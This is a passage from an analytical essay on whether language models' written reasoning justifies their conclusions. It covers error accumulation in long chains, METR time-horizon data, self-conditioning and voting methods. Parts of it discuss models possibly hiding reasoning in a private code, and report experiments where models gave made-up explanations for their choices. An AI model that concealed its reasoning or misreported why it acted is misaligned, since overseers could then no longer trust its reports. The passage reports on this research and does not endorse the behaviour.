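An experimenter can tell the two programs apart by changing the 5 to a 6, but not by reading alone. The original program now computes 14 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 14 and writes 44. The other program still writes 42 because it never reads the 5. Jia and Mu applied the same kind of test to models.

Levy and colleagues add two complications. A program could compute two numbers in each cycle and write down only the second, leaving 1, 5, 42 and omitting half of the intermediate results. It could also use a private code, for example by adding 10 to everything it writes and subtracting 10 from everything it reads. Its list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well as the original.

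Changing a step can show that the program uses it, but doesn't reveal the code. If an experimenter changes the 15 to a 16, the last entry goes from 52 to 54, which proves that the program uses the changed entry. But an experimenter who reads the 16 as sixteen will misunderstand what the program did with it. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* mentions evidence that models can improve on some tasks even when the steps they write make no sense as reasoning.

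There are good reasons to doubt that models generally use a code this foreign. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on huge amounts of ordinary language may lead models to use words with their ordinary meanings. OpenAI reports no evidence that GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted into the models' reasoning a sentence giving a reason to avoid an expected item, such as Einstein. These items appeared in over 99 percent of normal answers, but in only 7 to 44 percent after the insertion, depending on the model and the reason given. The researchers wrote the sentences in plain English, and the models did what an English reader would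 expect. A model evidently can use the sentences in its reasoning for what they mean, though it might also use the ones it writes itself in some other way.

Where the sentence appeared also mattered. The model treated the omission as the user's request when Hao and colleagues put the sentence in the user's message, but continued as if the thought were its own when they put it in the reasoning. These were case studies, but they bear on Burge's condition that the same reasoner takes a step and reuses it. The models seemed to distinguish their own steps from other people's by position, so they could mistake an inserted step for one of their own.

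### How people compare

Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left out the item. When the inserted reason was absurd, such as hatred of humans, the models cited it in 1 to 18 percent of cases. When it was more reasonable, they cited it in 14 to 71 percent. In the other cases, the models made up a different explanation, for example that Einstein overshadows scientists who also deserve a mention.

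Like the models, people can give a plausible reason that did not affect their choice. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by its quality.

Both cases concern explanations given after the fact. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it is more like a person's rough working on paper, which is usually incomplete. A mathematician who writes "clearly, N is odd" has skipped something she did in her head, and a program that writes 1, 5, 42 has skipped steps too. Her finished proof often differs even more from how she reached the result. She may have first believed the lemma about odd squares after trying 1 + 9 = 10 and 9 + 25 = 34, and found the argument about remainders a day later.

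That history does not undermine her warrant. Once she has followed the argument, it supports her belief even though it did not produce it, and she would stop calling the lemma proved if she found a gap in the argument. Burge's condition depends on whether the argument now supports the lemma for her, so it does not require faithfulness in the sense of an accurate history. One could test for this support as researchers test models, by giving her a copy of the argument with a mistake in it and seeing whether her attitude to the lemma changes.

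### Support for a reader and support for the model

A written argument may support its conclusion for someone who reads it, and it may have supported that conclusion for the model that wrote it. These are separate matters:

| | The model relied on the steps | The model got the conclusion another way |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are valid | They support the conclusion for the reader and for the model | They support it for the reader only |
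| The steps contain a fallacy | They support it for neither | They support it for neither, but the model may have other grounds |

Checking a proof, even with Lean's kernel, can establish whether its steps justify the conclusion, but not whether they influenced the model's answer. Experiments that change the steps help determine their influence, but they cannot show that a step is a good reason. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, for example, steps expressing hatred of humans influenced the lists but did not justify leaving out Einstein.

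The case in the top right cell is probably common for well-known lemmas. A model that learned from thousands of textbooks that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor may write out the smallest-divisor argument without relying on it. Any warrant the model has for the lemma then resembles that of a student who accepted the lemma from a teacher. Memory could preserve that warrant, but on Burge's later view of testimony, the warrant would be partly empirical, even though the text looks like an a priori proof.

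A reader who follows the argument doesn't need to know whether the model relied on the written steps, because the steps themselves give the reader a reason to accept the lemma. It does matter if the reader skips the argument and accepts the lemma because the model appears to have proved it. That reader is trusting whatever led the model to the lemma, which in a hint experiment might have been an invented remark about a Stanford professor.

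## Whether errors accumulate as a chain grows

In March 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time, as most chatbots do. His argument assumes that each token has the same small chance, e, of taking the answer off course, and that nothing later brings it back. An answer of n tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n, so a long enough answer will almost certainly fail, however small e is. The same formula expresses Hume's doubt about long demonstrations.

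To have even odds of finishing n steps without a mistake, a model needs an accuracy per step, p, for which p^n = 0.5. Taking the nth root of both sides gives:

p = 0.5^(1/n)

| Steps | Accuracy needed for even odds | Mistakes allowed for even odds | Mistakes allowed for 99 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99309 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 100,000 |
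| 10,000 | 0.99993 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions but solve for the length. A model with accuracy p can complete H steps with probability s, where:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, the figure rises to 693 steps, though the second model would score only slightly higher on a test of short questions. A fixed error rate therefore limits how long a chain can be, but a small improvement in accuracy can raise that limit substantially.

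Tokens are also a poor unit for this argument, because some token choices, such as "so" or "therefore", make no difference to a proof. The small model in *BoundaryEvo* got 84 percent of the answers right on competition problems, with chains that had a median length of 36,900 tokens. If every wrong token had led to a wrong answer, the model could have written only about one wrong token in 210,000. More likely, it made many mistakes that did no harm or that it later corrected.

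### Failure rates on longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025) noticed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results on 170 tasks, many of them in software, roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. With a constant risk, the horizon works like a radioactive half-life. A model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h), so doubling the length squares the chance of success.

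The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A constant risk implies that it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that these tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that AI agents recover poorly from mistakes.

People did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk, their success rate would have been 0.4 percent at 12 hours, but it was above 20 percent. (Ord gives 6.25 percent as the predicted rate for 12 hours, but that is the figure for 6 hours.) They may have been better at repairing earlier mistakes, although Ord points out that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

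In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of constant risk. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve with one more parameter, k, which makes the chance of success 0.5^((t/h)^k). With k = 1 this is Ord's original model, and with k below 1 the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed under each value of k.

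| Length of the task | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84 | 74 | 66 |
| Equal to the horizon | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Four times the horizon | 6 | 20 | 31 |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4 | 9 | 22 |

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the first few hours of a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. An agent then completes 50 percent of the one-hour tasks and 41 percent of the two-hour tasks. If the risk were the same for every task and every hour, it would complete only 25 percent of the two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first because nearly all the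 two-hour successes are easy tasks, even though the risk within each task is the same every hour.

Real tasks seem to differ in this way. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3 percent of tasks would have had the same result all six times.

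Zhao mentions another team that corrected METR's data for differences between tasks and got values of k above 1, which would mean that the risk rises as a task goes on. But that reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments on two open-weight reasoning models, using a task whose steps a program could check. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, the models became less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. A model may therefore be less reliable on a lemma that opens a long proof than on the same lemma alone, even before any mistake has spread.

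METR's position as of November 2026 is that models are rapidly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In May 2026 METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the chance of failing in any one hour of human work would be about 50 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26 percent for GPT-5 and 4 percent for a model with a 16-hour horizon. So e has changed from one generation of models to the next.

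METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people, not by how many steps they involve. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another. Difficulty for a model also doesn't rise evenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzes METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change their growth rate.

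METR also calculates these horizons from tasks that a program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Mathematics is mostly work that a program can score, at least when the author writes the proof in Lean.

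### When earlier mistakes are in the text

Sinha and colleagues tested whether e stays the same within a run, using a task that is difficult only because it is long. The model gets a list that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of many five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word and adds that word's number to a running total. If "table" is 12, "grape" is −7 and "river" is 30, the totals should be 12, 5 and 35. A model that gives 12, 6 and 36 has made only one mistake, because it correctly added 30 to 6 in the third turn.

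Nearly all the models got the first total right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, its chance of an error-free run would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier totals with ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history contained no mistakes, so length alone reduced it. It fell further as they added more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. They think this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them. Models with over 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after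 a correct history, still got worse when the history contained mistakes.

Self-conditioning makes recovery harder, because a model that has made one mistake is more likely to make another, including while it is trying to fix the first. It does not reduce the chance of a perfect chain, since it begins only after the first mistake. It also makes average error rates misleading. Most of the mistakes in a long run may come after the first one, so the average overstates how likely a model is to err when it has made no mistakes so far.

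Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations. But the system also removed their reasoning from previous turns, and Sinha and colleagues saw that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models may therefore have avoided the effect by not relying on their past work. A model can recompute a sum from the start, but later steps in a long proof usually have to build on earlier ones.

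Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, could add over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. On LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5 would have made about one fatal mistake per 10,000 additions in 2025.

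### Failures that begin early

A model can also fail by choosing the wrong approach at the start and then carrying it out well. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, looked for such failures in nine models working on mathematics, science and programming problems. At each token they measured the model's uncertainty, for example by how far the most probable token led the second. They trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the final answer would be wrong. The classifier used measurements from either the whole chain or only its first 128 to 2,048 tokens.

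For some combinations of model and test, uncertainty in the opening of the chain predicted failure better than uncertainty across the whole chain. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure, because the model appears to commit to a wrong path early, after which its uncertainty has little to do with the outcome. For other combinations, each further stretch of text improved the prediction, which they call persistent uncertainty. Their predictions about the two patterns held in 20 of 23 combinations. The results suggest that failures develop in more than one way, although the place where uncertainty best predicts failure may not be where the model went wrong.

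Persistent uncertainty is closer to what Hume and LeCun had in mind. In a committed failure, the risk is concentrated in one early choice. If a model picks a hopeless strategy at token 200, the next 5,000 tokens may follow from it without error, and a proof a fifth as long would also have failed.

### A million steps without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves with D discs, or 1,048,575 with 20. Models working alone went wrong within a few hundred steps at most. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that completed the 20-disc puzzle without a wrong move, using relatively small models that did not reason before answering.

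The system makes separate calls to a model for each move and tells it only what it needs for that move. It discards responses that look unreliable, such as those in the wrong format, and repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single response is correct with probability p, and all the incorrect ones agree with each other, which is the worst case. The correct move then wins with probability:

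1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

With p = 0.99, a few extra votes make an enormous difference:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The method works only if the correct answer is the most probable one at every step. If a model gets a step right only 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of a correct result to 16 percent. The votes also have to be independent. In the committed failures that Thoria and colleagues describe, a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and that answer then wins the vote.

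The effect of voting also depends on what the models vote on. Sinha and colleagues had models vote on the results of long additions, and this helped only slightly. Meyerson and colleagues had models vote after each move, so a mistake could not affect the next move. They could do this because they already knew how to divide the puzzle into moves, whereas in a proof, finding the right lemmas is often most of the work.

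Each call in this system is much like the forgetful solver at Levy and colleagues' whiteboard. It has no long history of mistakes to imitate and no record of why the discs are where they are, and it works from the position it receives. So a system can be extremely reliable over a million steps with almost nothing resembling preservative memory.

### Rechecking a proof

The formula (1 − e)^n assumes that mistakes are independent, that the model does not check its steps, and that the conclusion needs every step. A model that checks its steps does not fit the second assumption. If it also backtracks, it does not fit the third, because the conclusion no longer depends on the steps it withdrew. A chain with ten mistakes might therefore end in an argument with none, provided the model withdraws the mistakes and everything that depended on them.

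Voting draws a conclusion from several lines of reasoning instead of one, so the conclusion no longer depends on every response being correct. But it relies more heavily on the assumption that the responses' errors are independent, since ten responses that share a mistake are no more reliable than one.

Mathematicians face the same problem when they recheck their own work. One who rereads her proof an hour after writing it tends to see what she meant to write. After a few weeks, she has forgotten some of her thinking and has to follow the words on the page, which makes a gap easier to notice. Forgetting helps her here, although Descartes and Locke treat it as a threat to proof.

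When a model checks its work within the same context, any mistake is still in the text, along with the vectors computed from it. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning, but removing the earlier history reduced it. Checking a proof in a new conversation, without the chain of thought that led to it, may be the closest a model can come to the distance a person gets by leaving a proof in a drawer.

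Even then, the same weights do the checking, so the model may accept a bad argument just as it did the first time. A different model is a better check, as is a colleague with different training, but either can still miss the error. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's flawed proof for eleven years.

### When an error rate defeats a warrant

Suppose a model has proved a theorem in 1,000 steps, all of them correct, and has retained each one exactly. A reader who has not checked the proof knows that the model's error rate is 0.0001 per step. If mistakes are independent, the reader should put the chance that the proof contains no mistake at about 90 percent. The reader should be less confident than someone who has followed every step, but can still reasonably believe the theorem.

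If e is 0.001, the chance is only 37 percent. Schechter then seems right that the reader is not justified in believing the theorem on the strength of this proof, even though the proof is correct. The same would be true of the model, if it has beliefs and knows its own error rate. Even odds, which for 1,000 steps requires an accuracy of 0.99931 per step, is a lenient threshold. Someone relying on the result to build a bridge should demand much better odds. The threshold also changes if there is other evidence for the theorem, because a flawed proof can still have a true conclusion.

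In both cases, the error rate defeats the warrant for the conclusion, which depends on all thousand steps, but not the warrant for each separate step. If the lemma at token 50 took three steps and e is 0.001, the chance that all three are correct is 99.7 percent, and that chance is the same at token 5,000. Burge can therefore accept Schechter's verdict and still hold that memory preserves the warrant for every lemma. He can also deny that the model's reliability was ever a premise in the proof, as he does for memory's reliability.

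An error rate can defeat the warrant for a single step if it applies to that step in particular. If a reader learns that a model prone to self-conditioning had already made four mistakes by the time it reached lemma 5, the reader has a reason to stop relying on lemma 5 until someone has checked it, even with an exact record of what the model wrote. Learning about the pills that make people misremember what they have read has a similar effect.

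More specific evidence can also make a poor average irrelevant. GPT-5 failed about half the time on tasks near its horizon, but it succeeded every time on many of those tasks, and someone who knew a problem was one of them would have little reason to worry about the average. The same applies after a reliable check. A model might get one step in ten wrong and need thousands of attempts before Lean's kernel accepts its proof. Once it does, a reader who trusts the kernel and has checked the formal statement doesn't need the model to be reliable.
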